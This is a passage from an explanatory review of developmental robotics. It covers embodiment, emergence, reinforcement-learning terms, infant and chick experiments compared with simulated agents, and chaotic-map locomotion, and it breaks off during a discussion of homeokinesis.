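# Developmental robotics: how behaviour, cognition and values can emerge in embodied agents

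## What developmental robotics studies, and the ideas it relies on

Developmental robotics studies robots that start with few abilities and acquire more by moving, exploring and interacting with people, roughly as infants do. It draws on developmental psychology and neuroscience as much as on engineering, and many of its robots are simulated. The field goes by several names. Lungarella and Gomez list epigenetic and ontogenetic robotics (ontogeny is the development of an individual, as opposed to the evolution of its species), and other groups use autonomous mental development or cognitive developmental robotics.

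*Developmental robotics*, an early survey by Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), describes two aims of this work: using robots to test theories of how children develop, and borrowing from child development to build more adaptable machines. Robots are useful for the first aim because researchers can damage a robot's artificial nervous system to see what follows, which they may not do to an infant. Oudeyer (2010), in *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences*, argues that building robots has already changed how scientists think about animals and people, with examples ranging from insect navigation to the role of body shape in locomotion.

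The aims of building capable robots and explaining human development can conflict. A robot that learns to grasp in a way no infant does may work well but be a poor model of how infants learn. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, treats infancy as a source of mechanisms for robots, such as self-calibration and staged limits on movement, and sees no need for robots to follow the infant's timetable. Asada, Hosoda and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Developmental Robotics*, want both a new understanding of people and a design theory for humanoid robots that live alongside them.

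### Embodiment

Most of the field's arguments start from the body. Embodiment is the way a body's shape, materials, muscles and senses constrain every exchange between an agent and its surroundings. Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour*, explains it with a swinging arm. The arm can follow infinitely many paths, yet the distances between its joints never change. Write **e** and **w** for the positions of the elbow and the wrist, and L for the length of the forearm. At every instant

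|**w** − **e**| = L,

and because L is constant, the same fact limits the velocities of the two joints (the dots mark rates of change):

(**w** − **e**) · (**ẇ** − **ė**) = 0.

This means the wrist can circle the elbow only at a fixed distance. Every movement the arm makes satisfies both equations, including movements that no designer foresaw, so the equations don't determine which movement it makes.

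Kuniyoshi thinks this is why bodies help in unfamiliar situations. A network trained on labelled examples depends on particular pairs of inputs and outputs, whereas a bone keeps its length in any situation. The body also links the senses, since moving an arm changes the readings from joints, skin and eyes in ways that geometry determines. This reasoning is sound, but a constraint that holds in every situation may be useful in only some of them. *Physical AI* notes that how a body's mechanics help with control depends on the task, so engineers have to design body and controller together.

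Elsewhere in robotics, "embodied" has a less demanding meaning. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of large pretrained models for robots, counts a model as embodied if it learns from, or directly produces, the actions and observations of a physical or simulated agent. A model could meet this definition even if the mechanics of the body contributed nothing to its abilities.

### Emergence and development

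Emergence is the appearance of an organised behaviour or ability that no part of the system was programmed to produce. A standard example is infant kicking. Lungarella and colleagues report that the psychologist Esther Thelen found in 1981 that the path and rhythm of the kicks came from muscles, skeleton and nerves interacting within the limits of energy and surroundings. None of these components contains a plan of the whole kick, but kicking still depends on built-in features, such as the weight and springiness of the legs and the wiring of the nerves. To find out how much such starting conditions explain, researchers use the constructive method, in which they build an agent on a theory's principles, run it and compare it with infants.

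Development is lasting, cumulative change in body, control and knowledge, in which earlier abilities alter what the agent can learn next. An infant cannot reach well until she can steady her gaze, head and trunk. Once she can reach, she handles objects, which gives her experience she could not get before. *Physical AI* describes this in statistical terms, as a new motor skill changing the distribution of the data the learner will learn from. When a learner trains on a fixed dataset, its new skills do not change the data.

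Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, contrast ordinary training with a developmental approach. In ordinary training, engineers choose a task, design a representation for it, and write and run a program that uses the representation. Weng and colleagues argue that machine learning only adjusts parameters within what the engineers designed. In the developmental approach, engineers design a body to suit its surroundings and write a program without knowing which tasks the robot will face. They start the program at "birth", and people then raise the robot by interacting with it in real time. The program must form its own representations of the tasks it meets, and it must learn simple skills before the complex ones that depend on them, such as holding a pen before writing.

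Part of this contrast no longer holds, because large networks trained on images, text and data from many robots now form representations that no engineer designed. The loop between ability and experience is still a real difference, and so are the changes in the learner's body, reachable goals and social relations as it develops.

### From the child machine to a research field

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than developmental robotics. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write an adult mind by hand. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to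 evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection.

Turing imagined a machine pupil with no legs and possibly no eyes, and thought this mattered little so long as pupil and teacher could communicate. Developmental roboticists kept his idea of educating a machine but disputed much of the rest, and they treated the body as central. They also had evidence against his comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook. Lungarella and colleagues cite findings that one-month-old infants already move their eyes to compensate for head movements, with no lag.

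In the decades after Turing, the dominant models in cognitive science described thought as the manipulation of symbols by rules, with the body only carrying out the results. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, pointed out that such a system works only on the shapes of its symbols, which have meaning only for the people who read them. Harnad compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, going endlessly from one meaningless entry to another. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them.

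Harnad's own answer starts from the senses. The system keeps analogue copies of what reaches its sensors, which allow it to compare one horse with another. It then learns, mostly from experience, the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and other things they resemble. The name "horse" attaches to that learned category, and names combine into descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". This scheme requires sensors and learning, but not obviously a body that grows. Kuniyoshi reports a bolder view among researchers, that the problem may disappear if representations and language emerge from an agent's interactions with the world and with other agents, because they would then be connected to the world from the start. That remains a conjecture about what a complete developing system would do.

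Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, challenged the symbolic view on engineering grounds. He divided a robot's control among parallel units that each connected sensing to action and interacted little with the others. Their effects combined in the movements of the robot's body. Robots built this way had no central representation of the world, yet they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he named embodiment as one of the approach's two cornerstones. The other was situatedness, which means that an agent is placed directly in the world it has to deal with.

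*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, objected that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for research on complete agents, which could just as well operate in an operating system or a database, at lower cost. This is a fair objection to making robots the foundation of all artificial intelligence, but it has less force against research on infancy, which has to explain reaching and crawling, among other things. A harder question for Brooks is how far his method can go. Kuniyoshi accepts it for insect-like behaviour but doubts that it scales up to thought and communication, which he is certain need internal representations. *Physical AI* reaches a similar judgement about long-range planning and reasoning about absent events.

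Development is the proposed way across that gap, and one account of how it might work comes from psychology. In the dynamic systems view that Esther Thelen and Linda Smith published in 1994, an infant's abilities are patterns that form as brain, body and surroundings act on one another, without a central executive. Lungarella and colleagues summarise their evidence as showing that progress is messy and fluid, with spurts and occasional regressions, and looks little like the orderly stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. Thelen and Smith also reject the boundary between development and learning. Piaget held that learning has to wait until development has reached a certain level, while others hold that each drives the other. Lungarella and colleagues take no side, but hoped that robots would help to settle the question.

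Thelen was also one of the seven researchers who gave the field a programme. They first made their case to American funding agencies in an October 2000 white paper, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development*, and the article with the two recipes followed in *Science* in January 2001. Their biological evidence included an experiment in which surgeons routed nerves from young ferrets' eyes into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex took on a representation normally found in visual cortex, and the animals learned to perform visual tasks with it. Weng and colleagues inferred that common principles govern the development of both senses. The experiment supports that inference, but it falls far short of establishing the single program they hoped to find behind vision, language and planning.

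Minoru Asada's group in Japan proposed cognitive developmental robotics in the same year, and the survey by Lungarella and colleagues followed in 2003. By 2009 Asada and colleagues had proposed a developmental sequence from the fetus's first links between movement and sensation, through body representation and motor skill, to imitation, joint attention and empathy. They wanted the higher functions to develop within one system because designers understood these functions too poorly to build each as a separate module. Ten years later, Kuniyoshi also called for a single system that acquires one function after another from the bottom up. In the studies that *Physical AI* reviewed in 2026, researchers had typically demonstrated the mechanisms separately and over short periods.

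### Policy, reward, value estimate and prediction error

Many of the experiments use the terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Weng and colleagues describe an early developmental robot called SAIL. A human "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or a "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did. A simpler, hypothetical robot of this kind has one arm and needs three movements to touch a toy in front of it. The sitter presses "good" at the moment of contact.

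The reward is the number that training pushes the agent to increase over time: here 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 when nobody presses anything. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it senses, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. (A camera shows where a toy is and not how heavy it is, so in practice the rule may have to draw on past actions and sensations as well.) Training alters the policy to raise the expected total

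J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward that comes with the first movement, r₁ with the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A value estimate predicts the total discounted reward the robot will receive from its present situation onward. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy always reaches the button in three movements and earns a reward of 1 on contact, which ends the episode, then the correct estimate is 0.81 before the first movement, 0.9 before the second and 1 before the third. Because the estimate rises while the reward is still zero, training can give credit to a half-finished reach before the robot touches the button.

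Prediction error is the difference between what the agent expected to sense and what it sensed. If the robot expects a fingertip sensor to read 1 on the third movement, but the sitter has moved the toy and the sensor reads 0, the error is 1. The error doesn't measure whether the outcome is good or bad. For example, a toy that squeaks unexpectedly also produces an error, and the sitter may well press "good". Some researchers model curiosity by using prediction errors, or their decline, as a separate reward.

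Turing had already defined reward without mentioning feelings, as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur. He also saw that if a teacher uses only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. Ten thousand presses of SAIL's two buttons would carry at most ten thousand bits, about as much as two hundred words of uncompressed text. Turing concluded that a teacher needs other, "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. SAIL's handlers also taught the robot by pushing it along corridors before it navigated alone and by guiding its hand towards the toys.

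### Three meanings of "value"

Arguments about machines and values easily go wrong because the word "value" has three uses in this literature. One is the value estimate, a forecast of reward. The accuracy of the forecast has no bearing on whether the reward is worth pursuing.

An innate drive is a built-in signal that marks some states as better or worse before any learning. Neuroscientists use the term "value systems" for something similar. Lungarella and colleagues describe these as small groups of neurons whose fibres reach large parts of the brain and which send out a brief, uniform signal when something new, painful or rewarding happens. The signal affects how readily connections between neurons change, and so influences what the animal learns. Their survey separates innate value, which covers bodily needs and appetites, from acquired value, which depends on experience. An engineer who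 wires a low battery to a "bad" signal has given a robot an innate drive. The engineer chose that signal, though the robot may get better at predicting it with practice.

Human values, in the everyday sense, are the lasting priorities that guide a person's choices, such as honesty or the care of a child. Kuniyoshi means these when he asks that robots act in alignment with human values. A robot can have excellent value estimates and a working set of drives without having any such priorities. If someone taped down the "good" button, the robot would correctly raise its forecasts, but this would do nothing for what the sitter cares about. Acquired value goes a little further, since things that did not matter to an agent at the start can come to matter to it. But a sound that has come to predict food is very far from a commitment to somebody else's welfare, and anyone who claims that robots could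 develop values of their own has to explain how an agent gets from one to the other.

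## How researchers test whether a behaviour has emerged

Researchers use the constructive method to examine how much of an ability a robot developed by itself and how much its designers supplied. In the cycle Kuniyoshi describes, they first study infants and guess a small set of generative principles, which are rules simple enough to exist before the behaviour does, such as how a connection between neurons changes with use. They then run an agent built on these principles and compare its behaviour, and how that behaviour changes over time, with that of infants. Where the two differ, they revise the principles and repeat the cycle.

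He compares this to solving for an unknown equation. Write x for the complete state of the developing system. As a first approximation, development is the path that x follows under a fixed rule,

dx/dt = f(x), starting from x(0) = x₀,

where nobody knows the rule f or the starting state x₀. Developmental psychologists observe the path and try to infer the rule. Constructive researchers guess both f and x₀, compute the path and check it against the infant's. Because the rule is nonlinear, small errors at the start can grow into large differences later. If a simulated toddler behaves wrongly, the fault may lie in the rule or in a slightly wrong starting state, and the comparison alone can't settle which. This is one reason why Kuniyoshi's group simulates the fetus, since the uterus disturbs a developing body less than the outside world does.

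Readers can use the same reasoning to test any experiment in the field by listing what the researchers built in, what appeared that they had not built in, and what disappears when they remove one ingredient.

Researchers usually build more into an experiment than is obvious, including the agent's body, its learning rule, any reward, the actions it can take and its surroundings. If a simulated infant learns to touch a ball because programmers rewarded it for doing so, the programmers chose that goal, and at most the way the infant reaches for the ball emerged.

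Removing an ingredient, which engineers call ablation, is the most informative part of the test, but the results are easy to overinterpret. If the touching stops when researchers switch off the skin sensors, it depended on those sensors, though they may not have been enough to produce it. If the touching continues, the agent may have switched to using vision. How often a behaviour appears also matters, because agents of identical design start with different random connections and can end up behaving quite differently, which makes a single impressive run weak evidence.

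### Robots and simulated infants

The standard physical robot in this research is the iCub, a humanoid with the proportions of a four-year-old. It has two camera eyes, hearing, a sense of balance, joint sensors and pressure-sensitive skin with 4,000 receptors (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026, *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*). It is a demanding testbed because it is subject to real physics, but its hands are brittle and it is much bigger than a baby. Researchers therefore often use a simulated iCub, which can adopt poses that would damage the real one.

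MIMo, short for multimodal infant model, is a simulated infant whose body is made of simple shapes such as spheres and capsules. It senses the position, speed and force of its joints, its balance, touch over its whole skin and the view from two eyes. One version has mitten-like hands and 44 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), and a slower version with separate fingers has 88. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) extended the model from a single age of 18 months to any age between birth and 24 months, with size, strength and sharpness of sight to match. It still lacked hearing, smell and pain. MIMo can run faster than real time, which makes it practical to repeat an experiment with one thing changed.

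Researchers tested how MIMo's behaviour depends on the time signals take to travel between body and brain. They rewarded MIMo for touching a target with its right hand, and delayed its sensory signals by 0, 50 or 200 milliseconds. MIMo learned the task in every case, but more slowly with longer delays. At 200 milliseconds its hand moved unsteadily, somewhat as in ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The unsteadiness is a more interesting case of emergence than the touching, which was rewarded, because nobody programmed it and it went away when the researchers removed the delay. It is less clear whether delays make real infants unsteady, since people probably compensate by predicting the results of their own movements, which this MIMo could not do.

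To compare an agent with an infant, researchers also need to know what the infant feels and sees, which a camera across the room doesn't record. They can estimate this with motion retargeting, which transfers recorded movements to another body. López and colleagues (2026) used just under two minutes of recordings of one six-month-old, made with several cameras, to compute the infant's three-dimensional posture in each frame. They then moved the iCub, MIMo and EMFANT through the same postures and recorded their sensor readings. EMFANT is a simulated infant built from medical scans, with 162 muscle–tendon units, so it also provides estimates of muscle length.

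MIMo, which the researchers could resize to fit the infant, came within 4.6 millimetres of the recorded positions on average, for a body 66 centimetres long. To check touch, experts watched the videos and noted every contact between a hand and the body that lasted more than 280 milliseconds. The simulated iCub matched these contacts best, although it had copied the positions less accurately, so accurate posture evidently doesn't guarantee accurate touch. It placed 13% of the left hand's touches on the left leg, where the experts had counted 9%. The choice of body also affected the sensory recordings, which correlated at only about 0.4 between different bodies after the researchers had reduced them to a common form. When the researchers shuffled the recordings in time, the correlation was less than 0.2. No behaviour emerges in a replay, since every movement comes from the recorded infant,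 but researchers can use replays as a standard of comparison for agents that move by themselves.

Most simulated infants are also alone, whereas real infants are held much of the time. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added an adult caregiver to the MIMo simulation. An actor in a motion-capture suit held and stroked a newborn-sized doll in eight short scenes, and the simulated caregiver repeats her movements with MIMo in place of the doll. The software labels each contact on the infant's skin as coming from the infant itself, the caregiver or the surroundings. It also registers contacts on the back of the body, which video usually misses.

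The researchers checked these contacts by covering the actor's upper body with skin-safe paint, having her hold the doll in three poses and photographing the stains. The simulation reproduced most of the touched areas but largely missed the head, partly because a sphere is a poor model of a baby's head. When the researchers replayed the same scenes with a two-month-old body, the caregiver's touches shifted towards the torso, and the legs received fewer touches in several of the holds. The caregiver's movements had not changed, so the difference must come from the infant's body.

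However, this simulated infant is entirely passive. Its hands touch its body mostly when the caregiver's movements press them together, while real infants actively explore their own bodies. The simulator can therefore help explain what being held feels like, but explaining how an infant learns from being held would require a simulated infant that responds.

### Measuring how movement and sensation are related

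Some of the structure that researchers hope to find is invisible in posture and touch. They want to know how far one signal, such as a muscle's activity, helps to predict another, such as the stretch of a different muscle. One measure of this is transfer entropy. It is the amount by which knowing the past of a signal X reduces uncertainty about the next value of a signal Y, beyond what the past of Y already tells us. With a memory of one step,

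T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ).

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains once we know whatever comes after the bar. We measure it in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

Imagine a robot whose motor command at each step is 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. One step later, a sensor shows the same value with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. The sensor's past readings are no help in predicting its next one, so without the motor command there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone who knows the command has only the 10% chance of a wrong copy to worry about, and the uncertainty falls to

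−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The transfer entropy from motor to sensor is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per step. From sensor to motor it is zero, because the commands are random and sensor readings don't help predict them. An ordinary correlation could not have shown this difference because it has no direction.

Transfer entropy measures how much one signal helps to predict another, but a signal can be predictive without being a cause. If a hidden rhythm drives a muscle and, a moment later, a sensor, the muscle's activity will help to predict the sensor's even if the muscle never affects the sensor.

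Granger causality applies the idea behind transfer entropy to linear forecasts. X "Granger-causes" Y if adding X's past to a linear forecast based on Y's past makes the forecast of Y more accurate. For normally distributed signals, the two measures are equivalent up to a constant factor. With either measure, a hidden cause that affects both signals can make X appear to influence Y.

In *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*, Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues (2022) used Granger causality to study the apparently aimless wriggling and kicking of young babies. They recorded 12 newborns, aged up to ten days, and ten three-month-olds for 60 seconds each. The babies were awake, active and not crying, and nobody stimulated them. Twelve infrared cameras tracked 51 markers on each baby's body. The researchers fed the movements into a musculoskeletal model,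 scaled to each baby, and estimated the activity of 144 muscles and the sensation that each muscle's stretching would produce, which gave 288 signals per baby.

For every pair of signals, the researchers computed Granger causality in ten-second windows that moved forward a tenth of a second at a time. They counted a link as present only if it was stronger than 99% of the links in randomised data with the same mix of frequencies. A statistical method then grouped signals that had similar links, using no information about anatomy. It found 22 groups, or modules, each consisting of muscles placed symmetrically around joints such as the shoulders or knees. Almost every module contained signals from either muscle activity or sensation, but not both.

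The overall pattern and the speed of the joints were similar at the two ages, but the three-month-olds had fewer links within each limb. Between limbs, links that started from muscle activity became more common and those that started from sensation became rarer. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that early reflexes, in which a sensation sets off a movement, were fading, and that the infants were starting to move as if they anticipated what they would feel.

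The timing of the links changed as well. The researchers identified 12 recurring states, each a characteristic pattern of links across the whole body. Newborns stayed in a state for about 3.4 to 4.4 seconds on average, and three-month-olds for about 2.7 to 3.4 seconds (95% intervals). Transitions between states were statistically distinguishable from random ones only in the older group. Sequences of three states that recurred across babies were several times more common among the three-month-olds. In the University of Tokyo's *Spontaneous baby movements have purpose* (2022), Kanazawa calls this movement between states "sensorimotor wandering". He interprets the results as a sign that infants develop through exploration or curiosity, rather than only repeating the same actions.

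The case for curiosity is weaker than the case for structure. It relies mainly on the finding that the links which were rare in newborns tended to increase and the common ones to decrease, with a correlation of −0.44 between starting level and change. But some correlation of this kind is to be expected. If the levels at the two ages vary equally and correlate at 0.77, as the study reports, then the correlation between starting level and change has to be about

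−√((1 − 0.77)/2) ≈ −0.34,

whatever caused the changes. (The study used rank correlations, so the comparison is only approximate.) Most of the effect could therefore appear in babies with no taste for novelty.

The findings also call for caution because the study compared different babies at the two ages instead of following the same ones as they grew. The muscle signals are estimates that the model derived from movement, and in any such model, muscles that cross the same joint tend to stretch together. This may partly explain why the modules follow the joints, although the theory of embodiment also predicts that a body imposes order on its own signals.

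The study addresses only the first two parts of the three-part test. The babies' bodies and nervous systems were there from the start, and orderly links appeared, as did shared sequences by three months. The study does not show that spontaneous movement produces this order. To show that, researchers would have to prevent the movement, for example in a simulated fetus, and see whether the order fails to develop.

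### Raising chicks and machines alike

Another way to remove ingredients is to raise animals in an artificial world, a technique called controlled rearing. Newly hatched chicks suit this because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see from the moment they first open their eyes. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood's group at Indiana University combines controlled rearing with simulated agents raised in a copy of the chick's surroundings. In a lecture, Samantha Wood (2026) argued that the old dispute about what is innate was hard to resolve because researchers could not train models on the same experiences as a developing animal. If the experiences match, any difference in the results has to come from the learners.

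Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used data from chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it and staying near it. In the second week, researchers used the screens to test whether a chick preferred its object to a blank wall, and whether it could recognise the object from 11 new viewpoint ranges.

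In the recognition test, the other screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, turned to the angle from which the chick had always seen the familiar one. This made the test hard, because on most trials the unfamiliar object looked more like the remembered image, pixel by pixel, than the familiar one did.

The researchers then trained 312 simulated agents in virtual copies of the chambers. Each agent had a camera and could turn and move forwards or backwards. Its only reward was intrinsic and was higher when it saw something novel. The researchers tried three ways of computing novelty. After training, they froze the agents' networks to imitate how chicks, at a certain age, stop learning about the object they have imprinted on.

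| Result | Chicks | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank (chance is 50%) | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new viewpoints | 87% | 5% |

No one had rewarded the agents for staying near the object, so the preference emerged in some of them. It depended on the formula the researchers used to compute novelty. The agents spent 67% of their time near the object with one formula, 59% with another, and 50%, which is chance, with the third. They did much worse at recognition. About a fifth of them consistently preferred the wrong object, presumably because it resembled the image they knew. The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did, even though they had the same design and surroundings.

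In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that artificial networks can learn to recognise objects from such limited visual experience. They sent an agent through the virtual chambers to collect 10,000 images in each rearing condition, then trained several kinds of network on the images without labels. The networks developed recognition skills similar to the chicks'. Those that used the order of images in time to learn what belongs together also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewpoints as the chicks. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) points out that chicks rely heavily on time themselves, for example to separate objects from their backgrounds, so there was reason to expect it to matter.

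The networks had an easier task than the chicks, though. To score each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled examples of the test images. This measures whether the network contains the information needed to tell the objects apart. A chick gets no labels, and it must also care which object is its own and walk over to it. Together, the two experiments suggest that the images contained enough information to learn from and that the agents in the earlier study failed for some other reason, perhaps how they learned or how they turned what they saw into action.

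In these comparisons, as in the constructive method as a whole, a matching outcome does not show a matching mechanism. Pak and colleagues call a model "predictively adequate" if the average performance of the machines falls within the normal variation among chicks, but a model could meet this standard by learning in a way that no chick does. The networks in the 2024 study included convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, and transformers, which relate all its parts to one another. Both learned to recognise the object, so success at the task doesn't show which of them is more like a chick's brain, or whether either is. It offers even less support for broader theories. *Solving the origins of knowledge*, an overview from the same laboratory, proposes that brains develop by adapting to patterns in space and time to minimise the energy they need, but learners that save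 no energy could produce the same recognition scores.

Comparing errors, as Pandey and colleagues did, is a stricter test than comparing scores, because two systems can reach the same score with quite different mistakes. Removing the same ingredient from both the animal and the model is stricter still. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* shows what such a comparison could look like. The researchers raised some chicks with a virtual object that had surfaces and others with one that had none. The chicks recognised objects with surface features but not line drawings of the same objects. A good model of a chick's vision should fail in the same way after the same upbringing. If it recognises the line drawings, it has probably learned to see in a different way, even if its other scores closely match the chicks'.

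## Movement that arises from the body without reward or learning

A simulated infant can't discover anything about its body until something makes it move. The simplest method is to send random commands to its motors, which roboticists call motor babbling. The trouble is that there are far too many commands to try. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, estimated the number for a simulated humanoid with 18 motors. If each motor has only five settings and the robot updates them 50 times a second, then a single second of movement allows

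5^(18 × 50) = 5^900 ≈ 10^629

different sequences of commands. The number of distinguishable movements is much smaller, since a heavy limb smooths out rapid changes. But this hardly helps the babbling robot, because successive random commands mostly cancel out and leave the limb trembling around one posture.

Engineers can instead supply ready-made actions, such as a swipe or a grasp. Kuniyoshi objects that these primitives allow only a narrow range of interactions, and that neither method adapts to the body's mechanics. A robot with a heavier arm would receive the same random numbers, or make the same swipe, as before. He wanted one simple mechanism that would both explore movements and adapt them to the body. (Goal-directed exploration, in which a robot chooses outcomes to attempt, is a different answer to the same problem.)

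### Coupled chaotic maps

Kuniyoshi and Suzuki (2004), in *Dynamic emergence and adaptation of behavior through embodiment as coupled chaotic field*, gave every motor its own small source of chaos. Chaos is irregular behaviour that follows from a fixed rule, without any randomness, and in which tiny differences grow quickly. Their rule is a version of the logistic map, which turns one number into the next:

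f(x) = 1 − αx².

The designer sets the constant α. When each output becomes the next input, the numbers stay between −1 and 1. For most values of α between about 1.4011 and 2, the sequence never settles into a repeating cycle. With α = 2 and a starting value of 0.300, the next two numbers are 1 − 2 × 0.300² = 0.820 and 1 − 2 × 0.820² = −0.345. The table compares this sequence with one that starts at 0.301.

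| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Gap (before rounding the values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.001 |
| 2 | −0.345 | −0.341 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.005 |
| 4 | −0.162 | −0.179 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.011 |
| 6 | −0.796 | −0.753 | 0.042 |
| 7 | −0.266 | −0.135 | 0.131 |
| 8 | 0.858 | 0.964 | 0.105 |
| 9 | −0.474 | −0.858 | 0.384 |
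| 10 | 0.551 | −0.471 | 1.022 |

After ten steps the gap is about a thousand times as large and covers half the available range. Each step multiplies a small gap by roughly 2α|x|, which here is 4|x|. The gap shrinks when x is close to zero, as it does after step 4, and grows elsewhere, but on average it doubles with each step.

In the robot, each map takes as input the reading sᵢ from the sensor on its motor, rather than its own last output, so the command to motor i is uᵢ = f(sᵢ). Kuniyoshi also describes weak feedback from each map to itself and a little mixing between the maps' inputs. Apart from this mixing, the maps affect one another only through the body. When one leg pushes against the ground, the trunk tilts and the load on the other legs changes, which changes their sensor readings and the commands their maps produce.

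Shared input can synchronize chaotic maps. In a simple example, the body mixes the signals of two maps with α = 2, so that each receives 60% of its own last output and 40% of the other's. A gap d between the outputs becomes a gap of 0.6d − 0.4d = 0.2d between the inputs. The maps then stretch this gap by a factor of about 2 on average, so it tends to close. If the maps start at 0.3 and 0.8, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.22, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.001 in four steps. The maps now move together, although the value they share still varies chaotically. If each map received less than 25% of its input from the other, the stretching would outweigh the mixing and they would drift apart.

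In a real body, the way signals mix changes with posture and contact, and the mass of the limbs delays them. The body also responds more strongly to some rhythms than others. For example, a leg on a spring swings widely when the motor pushes it near its natural frequency, but barely responds to faster twitching. The sensors therefore carry mostly the rhythms that move the body strongly back to the maps, and the maps synchronise with them, a process called entrainment. A gait is a stable set of timing differences between the legs, so they need not move in unison.

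The pattern can also be temporary. Under suitable conditions, the system approaches one coordinated movement, stays near it for a while and then moves towards another. Researchers call this chaotic itinerancy. A 2019 review, *General Principles of Neurorobotic Models Employing Entrainment and Chaos Control*, credits it with giving robots fast and flexible responses.

### The twelve-legged robot

Kuniyoshi and Suzuki tested their maps on a simulated insect-like robot with 12 symmetrically arranged legs. Each leg hangs on springs and swings towards or away from the centre of the body. A sensor measures the leg's angle, the leg's map turns the angle into a number, and the motor applies a torque that depends linearly on that number. The robot started with random movements and developed regular locomotion within a few seconds.

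Tsukahara and Kuniyoshi (2008), in *Inducing Known Movements and Emerging Adaptive Movements*, studied how such a robot reacts to a sudden change in its surroundings. In the experiment Kuniyoshi reports, the robot walked across a flat square enclosure and hit a wall. The stable timing between its legs became chaotic. About 2.5 seconds later, its legs began to coordinate in a different way, and the robot moved off in a new direction.

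The researchers specified the body, its springs and sensors, the map and its constant α, the conversion from map output to torque, and the weak internal connections. These connections were symmetrical, so they favoured no particular gait. The researchers did not specify which legs should move together, which way the robot should go or what it should do at a wall. They used no reward, and nothing in the controller changed with experience. The locomotion and the change of coordination were therefore emergent by the definition used here.

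In the wall experiment, the collision upset the robot's gait, and any pattern that then carried it away from the wall could last because nothing disturbed it any more. The robot did not see the wall before hitting it and had no preference for open floor. Kuniyoshi shows only one recording of the event and doesn't report how often the robot got away.

The choice of body also mattered a great deal. *Organised chaos gets robots going* (Knight, 2004), a news report on the original simulation, says that with some starting values the robot walked on the spot. It began to scamper along only when the researchers placed a weight at one end. Four of its legs then seized up, and the front and back legs dominated the movement. Kuniyoshi's later account mentions the symmetrical structure but not the weight. Nothing in a symmetrical body favours one direction over another, and the researchers introduced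 a bias by changing the body while leaving the controller unchanged.

The material of the body also affects its movement. Horiuchi, Niiyama and Kuniyoshi (2017), in the Japanese conference paper *ソフトロボットの粘弾性によるカオス結合系の運動創発変化*, applied the coupled maps to a simulated and a real soft robot. In the simulation, a softer body made the movement less stable and more changeable, and the robot covered a wider range.

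This work does not establish that animals use chaos to find their movements. Knight quotes the biophysicist Roberto Fernández Galán, who found the approach intriguing but doubted that chaos plays a role in animal locomotion. Kuniyoshi's group later moved a simulated fetus using model spinal oscillators, which are more biologically realistic than the maps they replaced.

### Homeokinesis and differential extrinsic plasticity

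Der and Martius pursued much the same aim with connections that change as the robot moves. Their earlier work relied on a principle called homeokinesis. A robot that adjusts itself only to make its sensations predictable can succeed by standing still. Homeokinesis removes this solution by taking account of how sensitive the robot is to small disturbances. For a single joint, the robot adjusts its controller to reduce

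E = (ξ / L)²,

where ξ is the prediction error and L is the factor by which a small change in one sensor reading alters the next. A larger L lowers E, so small disturbances grow into movement. Once the movement becomes too wild to predict, ξ rises and checks the growth. With an error of 0.1, for instance, raising L from 0.5 to 2 lowers E from 0.04 to 0.0025, but only if the error stays at 0.1.

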